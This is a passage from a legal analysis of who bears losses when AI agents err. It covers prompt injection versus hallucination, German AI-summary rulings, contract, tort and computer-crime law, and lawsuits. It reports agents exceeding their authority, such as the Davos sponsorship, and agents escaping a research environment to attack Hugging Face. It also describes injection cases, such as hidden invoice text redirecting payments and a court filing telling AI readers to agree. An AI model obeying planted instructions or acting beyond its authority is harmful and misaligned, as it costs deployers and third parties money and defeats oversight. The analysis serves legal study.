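- They contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, including a connection between the publishers and companies with which they had nothing to do.
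- Google alone could influence the algorithms, and it could compare a summary with its sources.
- People can use the internet without AI summaries, whereas they need search results to find anything.
- The publishers couldn't sue the operators of the linked pages over statements those pages didn't contain, so protecting Google could have left them without a remedy.

The court also held that the chance to check a statement doesn't excuse the party that made it. It ordered Google not to repeat most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google announced in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). A spokesperson quoted by Security Management said the decision was "not yet final". The Hamm ruling wasn't final in June either, and that court had allowed an appeal to the Federal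 Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

Neither court awarded damages for a loss. In Munich the publishers obtained an interim injunction, for which German law doesn't require proof of fault. In Hamm the consumer association obtained an injunction and €260 for the cost of its warning letter. Someone seeking compensation for money lost through a false AI statement would normally have to prove more, including fault and the amount lost.

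Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees these rulings as converging with a Hamburg decision about a chatbot's fabrication and a Frankfurt decision. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for a false summary but dismissed the case because the summary wasn't false.

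A Berlin ruling of 1 June 2026 fits the pattern less well. A perfume company complained that Google's summaries used its trademarks to point users to cheaper imitations. The court held that users would see the summaries as search information rather than Google's own advertising. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers this approach, partly because wider liability could encourage providers to remove too much. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) considers the Berlin and Munich rulings compatible. The Berlin summaries largely repeated what the search results contained, with a link for each statement, whereas the Munich summaries added claims of their own. Trademark liability also depends on a narrower question, which is whether Google used the names to promote its own business.

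A provider may find it easier to deny responsibility for a falsehood planted through prompt injection than for one its AI invented. If an attacker plants a false accusation on a web page and an AI summary repeats it, the claim does appear in a source, and the victim can in principle sue whoever planted it. That would weaken two of the Munich court's reasons, though Google would still have written the summary in its own words.

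### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously. It applies to any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the system, which covers developers, suppliers, deployers and users.

Lee and colleagues explain that AB 316 doesn't make any of them strictly liable, and that defendants can still present other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (the division of responsibility between several parties).

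Suppose the unpaid vendor in the invoice case sues the company in California over the consequences of the missing $48,000. In version B, AB 316 prevents the company from defending itself by arguing that the agent invented the account number on its own. The company can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the error, that the vendor would have suffered the same loss anyway, or that the agent's supplier was partly to blame. In version A, it can also blame the thief, because a person's crime is not the AI's autonomous conduct. AB 316 therefore limits the deployer's defence more when the agent hallucinates.

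### Contracts that no human read

A business can also lose money through a contract its agent makes. Suppose the company lets a second agent buy office supplies. An employee asks for 40 chairs at $120 each, and the agent orders 400. The seller wants $48,000 instead of $4,800.

A company can't escape a contract just because no human approved it. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if nobody was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. According to the official comments, the program is a tool, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. The comments add that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and that courts could then interpret the statute accordingly.

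UETA gives the company little help with the mistake itself. Under section 10, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program can cancel the transaction if the program gave no chance to correct the error and the person reports it promptly and returns what they received without having benefited from it. This protects a shopper who types 400 instead of 40 on a website. It probably doesn't protect a company whose own agent gets the number wrong, because no individual made the error. If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, a party that followed it can avoid the effect of an error that the other side would have caught by following it too. Otherwise, the parties' contract and other law, including the law of mistake, apply.

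The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has legal force only where a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

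Under this exception, the company must show both that the order for 400 chairs was a surprise and that the seller had reason to notice. An order of that size from a company with 35 employees might be reason enough, but the same order from a hotel chain would look normal.

### Quoine v. B2C2

When programs make a contract, it is hard to say who "knew" about a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used an algorithm to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems cut off its feed of outside market prices and triggered forced purchases of ether for other traders. B2C2's program sold them about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

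Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. The majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set a price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case market data was missing, but he hadn't expected someone else's error to trigger it. The majority also held that the buyers had been wrong about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades. It therefore upheld B2C2's claim for breach of contract.

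The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would obviously have recognized a price 250 times the market rate as a mistake.

The majority's test suits programs that always produce the same output for the same input, because the programmer's intentions can explain what such a program does. It is much less informative about a language model, because nobody at the developer or the deployer thought about 400 chairs when training or configuring the purchasing agent. If the seller also uses an AI agent, a court looking for a programmer who knew of the mistake will almost always find nobody, and the contract will stand. Mance's approach would give the company a better chance, because a judge could ask whether a human seller would have recognised the order as an error.

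### If the other side planted the instruction

The US contract law rule on one-sided mistakes fits prompt injection well. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party can cancel a contract over its own serious mistake about a basic assumption if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or caused it through its own fault, unless the mistaken party bore the risk. A seller that hides an instruction on its product page telling purchasing agents to multiply every order by ten has caused the mistake. The seller also can't claim that the agent had apparent authority, because it couldn't reasonably have believed that the buying company wanted the 400 chairs its agent ordered.

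A claim based on mistake or lack of authority avoids two problems that a fraud claim would face. A hidden instruction is a command rather than a false statement of fact, and it is addressed to a program rather than a person. Courts could get around both problems.

The company is in a much weaker position if an outsider planted the instruction and the seller knew nothing about it. The seller received an ordinary order and may already have shipped the chairs. Under US misrepresentation law, which covers a similar situation, someone led into a contract by an outsider's lie generally can't cancel if the other side acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the lie, and has given something of value or materially relied on the deal.

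The table applies these US rules to the order for 400 chairs.

| Cause of the wrong quantity | What the seller knew | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invented it | Had no reason to suspect an error | The order stands |
| The agent invented it | Had reason to know of an error | The company can probably cancel |
| An outsider planted it | Had no reason to suspect an error | The order probably stands, especially after shipment |
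| The seller planted it | Knew | The company can cancel |

The seller in the second row has a counterargument, because a party can bear the risk of a mistake if it knew its information was limited and went ahead anyway. A company that lets an agent place orders without review, knowing that language models hallucinate, has arguably done that. The argument is weaker if the seller saw the error and kept quiet to profit from it.

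Real attempts to influence agents may be less clear-cut. Google's search of the web, described earlier, found site owners who planted text asking AI assistants to recommend their business. If such text leads an agent to choose a more expensive chair in the right quantity, the seller will call it advertising. The company's case would be stronger if the seller had hidden the text from human visitors, since advertisers normally want people to see their ads.

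### The Davos sponsorship

A dispute that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, and that *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells, shows how hard it can be to apply the rules on authority. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

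Nothing in this account suggests a prompt injection. The agent's promise would count as a hallucination only under the broader definition that includes actions unfaithful to the task.

If the dispute had gone to a court that applied US agency law, Heyneman could have argued that the agent had no actual authority to arrange a sponsorship. He had asked for access to the event, and permission to seek a speaking slot or a meeting doesn't obviously extend to a five-figure payment. The businessman could have replied that Heyneman gave the agent apparent authority by allowing it to negotiate for him. Much would depend on whether the messages appeared to come from Heyneman himself. If they did, the businessman had no reason to consider an agent's authority.

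A court that treated the agent as Heyneman's tool would probably hold him to the promise. The law of mistake wouldn't help him much, because companies do pay such sums for sponsorships and the businessman had little reason to suspect an error. Heyneman could also have ratified the deal by knowingly accepting the sponsor's benefits. Paying to attend wouldn't count as accepting them unless the payment was part of the sponsorship.

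No court decided any of this. The organisers controlled admission, so they could put pressure on Heyneman without suing him. The €4,000 is therefore poor evidence of what he legally owed. A court might have ordered him to pay the full sum or nothing.

### Does a user who sets only the goal hire a contractor?

Yao argues that Heyneman's position resembles that of someone who hires an independent contractor. US tort law distinguishes contractors from employees mainly by control. An employer that decides how the work is done is generally liable for harm its employees cause on the job, while a client who asks only for a result is generally not liable for harm caused by the contractor's methods. Heyneman set a goal, and the agent chose whom to contact, how to negotiate and what to offer.

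Yao argues that responsibility should move from the user to whoever built or deployed the agent without safeguards, such as a spending limit or a confirmation step before large commitments. But users who knowingly grant an agent broad authority to pay or sign contracts may, in Yao's view, share the blame.

The main objection is that users choose to delegate and benefit from doing so. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of the person or organisation that deploys them. A company is responsible for its human writers' errors and the contracts its human agents sign. If it could avoid that responsibility by using software, it would have a reason to replace people with less reliable software. Schneier is writing mostly about companies and doesn't address Yao's paper. The objection is weaker for a private user, who may be unable to inspect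 or limit a product beyond the settings its supplier offers.

The comparison with a contractor is also weak because a victim can sue a human contractor, who may be insured, but can't sue an AI agent. If the user isn't liable either, the victim has to pursue a developer or supplier, perhaps in another country. Yao acknowledges that some victims would need mandatory insurance or a compensation fund because the liable party couldn't pay.

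The contractor rule also covers torts, such as negligence, not promises. Independent brokers and lawyers regularly sign agreements that bind their clients, because they have the authority to do so even though they aren't employees. Heyneman could still have owed the 24,000 francs even if his agent resembled a contractor. The German clinic couldn't have relied on the comparison either, because German unfair competition law allows injunctions against a business for violations by its contractors as well as its employees.

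The company in the invoice case would have even less protection under Yao's argument. Yao would probably not blame the employee who asked the agent to pay the day's invoices, because the employee set only a goal. Yao would instead hold responsible whoever gave the agent its powers without adequate limits. The company decided to let its agent pay a new account without asking anyone, so it would remain responsible, perhaps together with the agent's supplier.

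## Foreseeability, and what an attacker's crime does to the deployer's liability

Suppose the unpaid vendor in the invoice case misses its payroll and has to pay $6,000 in penalties and loan charges. The company that deployed the agent normally still owes the $48,000 price, because a contractual debt doesn't depend on whether the company was careless. The extra $6,000 is harder to recover. To claim it in negligence, the vendor has to show that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the company's position would have anticipated harm of that kind. In version A, the company will also argue that the thief caused the loss.

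### Where foreseeability enters a negligence claim

US courts consider foreseeability at three stages, as Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*. The last is proximate cause, which limits how far liability extends and which English lawyers call remoteness.

| Stage | Question | Who decides in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did the defendant have to take care to protect someone like the claimant? | The judge |
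| Breach | Was harm likely and serious enough to call for precautions the defendant didn't take? | Usually the jury |
| Proximate cause | Was the harm of the same general kind as the risk the defendant created? | Usually the jury |

A claim that fails at the duty stage never reaches a jury, and states differ on how easily that happens. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless strong reasons of policy or principle weigh against it. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, which gives a defendant a better chance of having the claim dismissed early.

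The disagreement goes back at least to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard accidentally knocked a passenger's package loose, and it fell. It contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, standing some distance away. The majority of New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have predicted harm to her. The dissenting judge would have left foreseeability to the jury as part of proximate cause.

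When deciding whether a defendant breached its duty of care, most US courts don't require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Courts also judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time.

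Proximate cause depends more on what actually happened. Even if the defendant should have foreseen some harm, the claim can fail if the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unexpected.

### How generally to describe the harm

Almost any accident is foreseeable when described broadly enough and unforeseeable when described in every detail. The two invoices can be described at several levels of detail.

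| Description | Would a reasonable deployer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| An agent that can make payments sends money to the wrong account | Yes |
| An agent obeys payment instructions that an outsider planted in an email | Yes, at least by 2026 |
| An agent invents an account number | Probably |
| The invented number happens to belong to a stranger | Only as an unlikely coincidence |
| White text on page two of one vendor's invoice makes the agent send $48,000 to one particular thief | No |

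The vendor will use the first description and the company will use the most detailed one it can. Several scholars' arguments support the company's approach. Abungu cites Yavar Bathaee, who asked how a "reasonable person" could foresee what an AI system does if the people who built it can't. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argued that an AI system's unforeseeable actions often break the causal link between a human mistake and the harm, even when the claimant can prove the mistake.

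On the other side, Gabriel Weil argues that developers should be liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unpredictable. Weil would apply this test at the proximate cause stage. Maarten Herbosch argues that liability remains possible as long as a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Herbosch thinks AI's unpredictability calls for targeted refinements to negligence law, not an overhaul.

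Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, also focuses on proximate cause and divides AI risks into three groups. If people misuse AI maliciously, ordinary rules on intentional wrongs and negligence apply. If AI malfunctions, the resulting damage is usually foreseeable. The difficult group is alignment failures, where an AI system pursues goals other than those people gave it. Experts often warn about these failures in general, but can rarely predict a particular one. Lior would have courts describe the risk broadly, because AI companies sell their products despite knowing about the problem. Otherwise, developers and users could escape liability by arguing that the technology is unpredictable.

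An invented account number fits Lior's category of malfunctions. Prompt injection is harder to classify, because someone else's malice causes the agent to malfunction. But this path to harm is hard to call unforeseeable. Attackers and researchers have followed it many times, changing only the wording of the injected instructions and where they hide them.

The law already allows foreseeable harm to be described with some generality. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, although the explosion was not.

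But a description can also be too broad. If "AI can cause harm" were enough, foreseeability would never limit anyone's liability. The law requires foreseeability because people can't guard against risks they don't know about, so the description should be specific enough to suggest a precaution. A company that knows its agent may accept false bank details from an email can check the details before paying, without knowing which email will contain them or what colour the text will be. By that standard, the second description in the table is about right for version A and the third for version B.

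### Whether Abungu's proposal covers deployers and financial loss

For states that examine the facts closely, Abungu proposes that courts deciding duty treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed.

In one of the paper's examples, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. Under a fact-specific approach, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this particular scheduling error, and might win before trial. Under Abungu's approach, the patient's family would only have to show a personal injury within one of the broad categories. The developer could still argue before the jury that it took reasonable care or that the specific harm was unforeseeable.

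Abungu's main justification is that developers choose to build unpredictable systems. They could use simpler, interpretable models, such as decision trees, but they prefer the accuracy and flexibility of large neural networks. Letting them use that unpredictability as a defence would therefore be unfair. One objection is that unpredictability is inherent in systems this capable, so developers don't really choose it. Abungu replies that they still choose to use such systems despite known risks. This reply is persuasive about responsibility, but using a simpler model is harder than Abungu suggests, because no decision tree could do the work of a general-purpose agent.

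The proposal doesn't cover the vendor's claim, because it concerns developers and excludes purely economic losses such as a missed payroll. It excludes these losses because tort law has traditionally protected people's bodies more strongly than their finances.

Part of the reasoning about developers also applies to deployers. The company in the invoice case didn't design the model, but it chose to let the agent pay new accounts without human approval. Like the developer, it gave up control for convenience. The comparison is weaker for a small business that bought a finished agent and couldn't change its settings. Herbosch's position is easier to apply to deployers because it covers users and doesn't depend on who designed the system.

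The vendor may not need a new rule on foreseeability. Abungu considers existing law on breach and proximate cause fair to claimants, and those rules also apply to deployers. The vendor's loss was purely financial, which is a greater obstacle to its claim than foreseeability.

### When a crime ends the first wrongdoer's responsibility

A superseding cause is a later event that a court treats as ending the defendant's responsibility for the harm. Under section 448 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, another person's intentional crime is normally a superseding cause, even if the defendant's carelessness gave the criminal the opportunity. The defendant remains liable if it realised, or should have realised, that it might be creating such an opportunity and that somebody might take it.

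Under section 449, a crime doesn't end the defendant's liability if the likelihood of that crime is one of the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless. Without this rule, a security guard who slept through a burglary could always avoid liability by blaming the burglar. The newer Restatement (Third) reaches a similar result in section 34, which limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

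English courts have reasoned similarly. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because locking the door should have prevented just such a theft. His contract with the householder mattered too, since English law imposes no general duty to protect strangers from criminals.

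Data breaches are the closest modern comparison. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers stole the personal data of about 62,000 current and former employees of a Pennsylvania health system and used some of it to file false tax returns. The employees said UPMC had required them to provide the data and then stored it without adequate security. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that UPMC owed them a duty of care and that the hackers' crimes didn't remove it.

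In 2014, a federal court in Minnesota let banks sue the retailer Target over stolen card data. The banks alleged that Target had disabled a security feature and ignored warnings as the attack began. In both cases the courts assumed the allegations were true when deciding whether the claims could proceed, and neither court found that the defendant had been careless.

In version A, the result depends on what the company did wrong. If it let the agent take bank details from an email and send money to that account without any check, it was careless mainly because someone might send false details. The theft is that risk coming true, so it shouldn't count as a superseding cause.

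The company has a better defence if its carelessness created a risk unrelated to the theft. Suppose it had ignored reports that the agent sometimes paid the same invoice twice. That would be careless, but it would create a risk of double payment, which is unrelated to a thief redirecting a single payment. The vendor therefore has to identify a failure that made this type of theft more likely.

The Grok theft shows what evidence of foreseeability might look like. According to its own developer, Bankr had once blocked Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, so it could hardly argue in court that nobody had thought of it.

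Section 449 applies to innocent acts as well as crimes. If an agent corrupts a customer's report because a publisher planted text to protect its articles from copying, the deployer can't escape liability just by blaming the publisher. The claimant still has to show that the deployer should have guarded against such text.

#### Sharing the loss with a thief nobody can find

Even if the crime doesn't end the company's liability, a court may divide responsibility between the company and the thief. Suppose a jury assigns 80% of the responsibility for the vendor's $6,000 loss to the thief and 20% to the company. If each wrongdoer owes only its own share, the company pays $1,200 and the vendor will probably never recover the other $4,800. If the company is liable for the whole amount, it pays $6,000 and can try to recover $4,800 from the thief.

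Under section 14 of the Restatement (Third)'s volume on apportionment, a defendant who is liable for failing to protect the claimant from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is also liable for the wrongdoer's share of the damages. State law varies, and whether the deployer must pay the attacker's share can matter as much to a victim as whether the deployer is liable at all.

#### Without a criminal

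In Version B, nobody planted anything, so the company cannot point to a crime as a superseding cause. It has to argue instead that the error was unforeseeable or too remote.

The company's best argument is that the invented account number belonged to somebody only by coincidence, so the company might have expected a failed payment but not a successful one to a stranger. The vendor can answer that a check on account numbers should prevent payments to the wrong account, and that luck affects only how often they happen. The vendor's answer seems stronger, since a driver who runs a red light usually hits no one but is still liable for a crash.

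The loss in Version A required no such coincidence, because the thief chose a working account and wanted the money to arrive. The company can blame the attacker, but the attacker's intent also makes the loss a less accidental result of the company's carelessness.

### What deployers had been told

A claimant can use public warnings to show that a reasonable deployer would have known about prompt injection. By the middle of 2026 there were several:

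- In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'", in a passage quoted by Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*.
- In the same month, David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to prevent it completely.
- On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from five countries published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. They were CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States, and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

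The three warnings prove different things. OpenAI's statement is good evidence of what OpenAI knew, but a small business owner may never have read it. The British post is for people who build and secure software. The joint guidance is more useful against deployers because it addresses organisations that adopt agents. CISA's announcement of the guidance warns about privilege escalation (gaining more access than intended) and unexpected behaviour, and recommends threat modelling, continuous monitoring and regular security assessments. The announcement doesn't mention prompt injection by name.

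Courts judge foreseeability as of the time of the conduct, so somebody who connected an agent to a bank account in early 2023 could more plausibly claim ignorance than somebody who did so in June 2026. The Grok theft happened only three days after the joint guidance appeared, but that timing would help Bankr little, given its own earlier block.

Khanna argues that deployers should have a duty to take reasonable precautions against prompt injection, and cites a website security case as a precedent. In 2003, the clothing company Guess settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had failed to protect customers against attacks such as SQL injection, which was already a common vulnerability. The comparison supports a duty to deal with known weaknesses, but a settlement doesn't bind courts, and SQL injection, unlike prompt injection, had a reliable fix.

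In version B, the claimant can point to developers' warnings that models make mistakes, published hallucination rates and the long public record of invented facts. A deployer would struggle to claim in 2026 that it had never heard of hallucination. It could more reasonably say that it had heard of models inventing answers in chats, but not account numbers in payments.

Juries may give such distinctions little weight. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. Monroy's prediction also describes a risk of hindsight bias, since a failure looks easier to predict after it has happened.

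#### The reply that nobody could have prevented it

The same warnings can help a deployer. If experts agree that prompt injection is unsolved, the deployer can argue that reasonable care wouldn't have stopped the attack. That would undermine the claim on both breach and causation.

This reply is mistaken because preventing losses is a separate problem from making a model reliably ignore planted instructions. The second problem is unsolved, but a company can still prevent many of the resulting losses. In version A, comparing the account number with the vendor record would have stopped the payment even though the model had followed the thief's instructions. And if a company knows that a weakness has no fix, giving the agent unrestricted access to money looks more careless.

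The reply is stronger where outside checks don't work well. An agent that summarises web pages for a research team has no list of correct answers to compare its work with, so a planted falsehood may get past every sensible precaution. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises the broader problem that negligence may be an inadequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. When a deployer has taken reasonable care, negligence law leaves the loss with the victim, however foreseeable the harm was. Liability therefore often depends more on whether the deployer's precautions were enough than on whether anyone could have foreseen the attack.

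### Why a foreseeable financial loss may still go uncompensated

The vendor's $6,000 is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that doesn't result from injury to a person or damage to property. Under the Restatement (Third)'s volume on economic harm, nobody has a general duty to avoid causing such losses unintentionally, so a claimant has to show that an exception applies.

The English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972) shows that the rule can allow recovery for some losses from an accident but not others. Contractors carelessly cut a power cable and stopped a nearby steelworks for more than 14 hours. The owner recovered £368 for the metal ruined in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it, but nothing for the £1,767 profit on four more batches it couldn't produce without power, although that loss was just as foreseeable.

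Judges give two main reasons for the rule. One is that financial harm spreads. If the vendor can't pay its staff, the staff may be late with their rent, and their landlords may miss loan payments. Each step is foreseeable, but if all of these people could sue, one wrong payment might lead to dozens of claims. The other is that businesses can often deal with the risk in their contracts.

California's Supreme Court applied the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Thousands of households had moved out temporarily, and local businesses had lost their customers. Although the businesses' losses were foreseeable, the court refused to let them claim purely economic losses in negligence.

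US courts disagree about how the rule applies to data breaches. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let the UPMC employees claim financial losses because the duty to protect their data existed independently of any contract. In the same year, a federal appeals court applying Illinois and Missouri law rejected a claim by banks against the supermarket chain Schnuck Markets after hackers stole its customers' card data. The banks wanted the cost of replacing cards and refunding fraudulent charges, but the court limited them to the remedies in the card networks' contracts.

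The vendor would probably lose under either approach. The company's obligation to pay the invoice comes only from their contract, so even in Pennsylvania the vendor would struggle to identify a duty independent of it. The vendor would have to claim the $6,000 in contract, and contract law limits recovery for losses the parties didn't have in mind when they made the agreement. A customer whose private records the agent had emailed to the thief would have a better claim in Pennsylvania, since the company would have been careless with that customer's data.

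Negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss, but negligent misrepresentation is an established exception, which is why Jake Moffatt could recover from Air Canada. An agent that gives bad advice may therefore expose its deployer to more liability than one that silently misdirects a payment.

Deleted data is harder to classify. If a deployer's agent destroys a customer's database, the customer will call that property damage and the deployer will call it economic loss. In insurance cases, some US courts have treated lost data as physical damage and others haven't.

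Singapore has no separate rule excluding claims for purely financial loss. Since *Spandeck Engineering v Defence Science & Technology Agency* (2007), its courts have applied the same duty test to every kind of loss, though a claim for purely financial loss can still fail if the parties' relationship was not close enough. The vendor might do better there because it was dealing directly with the company, which knew who was waiting for the payment.

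### The attacker's own liability

The thief in version A is liable for the whole loss, and the victim can sue for fraud or for the return of the money. In practice, the thief is hard to find. The Grok attacker reportedly offered to return money only after being identified.

US computer crime law doesn't fit these attacks well. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, targets people who enter computers without permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to search a licence plate database. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access under the statute, because access is either allowed or not, and he was allowed to use the database.

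Khanna argues that an indirect prompt injection does not bypass any access barrier, because the attacker writes somewhere they are allowed to write, such as their own website, and the agent reads the text and acts with permissions it has. How difficult this makes it to apply the statute depends on the offence.

| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove | Difficulty with indirect prompt injection |
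|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation or beyond it | The attacker never enters the system, and the agent has permission |
| Computer fraud, (a)(4) | Unauthorised access as part of a fraud | The same |
| Causing damage, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmitting a program, information, code or command, and intentionally causing damage | It may be unclear whether ordinary language counts, or whether text on a web page was "transmitted" to the victim |

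The gap may be narrower than Khanna suggests. The third offence doesn't require access, and its wording includes "information" as well as code. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a federal appeals court accepted that a flood of ordinary phone calls and emails could be a transmission that damaged a company's systems. A planted instruction that makes an agent delete files fits this offence fairly well, but one that redirects a payment fits less well, because the statute defines damage as impairment of data or systems, and the computers in version A keep working.

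A separate federal rule punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. Prosecutors could use it to treat the agent as the attacker's instrument, so the software's lack of criminal intent wouldn't matter. Courts would still have to decide whether the agent's choices made the attacker too indirect a cause of the result.

Prosecutors can charge version A as wire fraud, without using the computer crime statute. Wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money by false pretences through electronic communications, and false bank details in an email are a simple example. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors don't have to prove that a victim justifiably relied on the lie, so it should matter less that no human read the hidden text. The gap in US law is widest for attackers who make an agent reveal information without taking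 any money.

England's Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false representations submitted to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 also covers someone who causes a computer to perform a function in order to gain unauthorised access to data, which describes a prompt injection that steals data better than the American idea of a gate does.

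Khanna would amend the US statute to cover attackers who make an authorised system act outside its user's purposes. The amendment would help prosecutors, but it would need careful wording, because it might also cover a shop that plants text to make an agent recommend its products. It would do little for victims unless somebody could identify the attacker.

### What courts had decided by December 2026

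No known court ruling has decided who must bear a loss caused by prompt injection. The chatbot rulings in Canada and Germany concerned false answers that no attacker had caused.

A US judge took away a man's right to file documents electronically after he attempted a prompt injection in a court filing, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026). The man, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group, hid instructions in white, 3-point text telling any AI system that read the document to agree with him. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse". The ruling shows that a court can treat planted text as misconduct by its author, but the case involved no financial loss and no deployer.

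The best-known lawsuits over AI agents concern a different kind of failure. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models left the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 29 September, a public interest group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California. LASST alleges unfair business practices and violations of the state's computer access law (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

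Two more suits followed in November. Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued OpenAI on 16 November, also accusing it of obstructing the state's investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

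California's case raises the problem of how to describe a harm. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". These allegations are consistent only if OpenAI could foresee the general danger without predicting what the agents would do. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing and missed signs that agents had already escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

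LASST's suit may test what it means for a company to know what its agents are doing. It alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. California's AB 316 could also matter if OpenAI argued that the agents acted on their own.

None of the three suits would resolve the invoice case. No one alleges that the attack on Hugging Face began with a planted instruction, so OpenAI has no outside criminal to present as a superseding cause. OpenAI also developed the models and ran the agents itself, whereas most deployers buy their agents from someone else. The claimants want court orders, with civil penalties in California's case, rather than damages for a victim's loss. The courts could decide all three suits without ruling on pure economic loss.

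The AI developer Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* the day after LASST filed its suit.

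## How much care a deployer must take

Even when a loss was foreseeable, a court has to decide whether the deployer did enough to prevent it. Suppose the company in the invoice case had bought a model that resists injections and installed a filter, but nobody called vendors to confirm new bank details. A deployer could always have done more, so the court needs a way to tell a careless omission from a reasonable one.

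### The Hand formula

The best-known US test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit appeals court decision by Judge Learned Hand. In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour after workers from a tug adjusted its lines badly. It hit a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat if anyone had been aboard to notice the leak.

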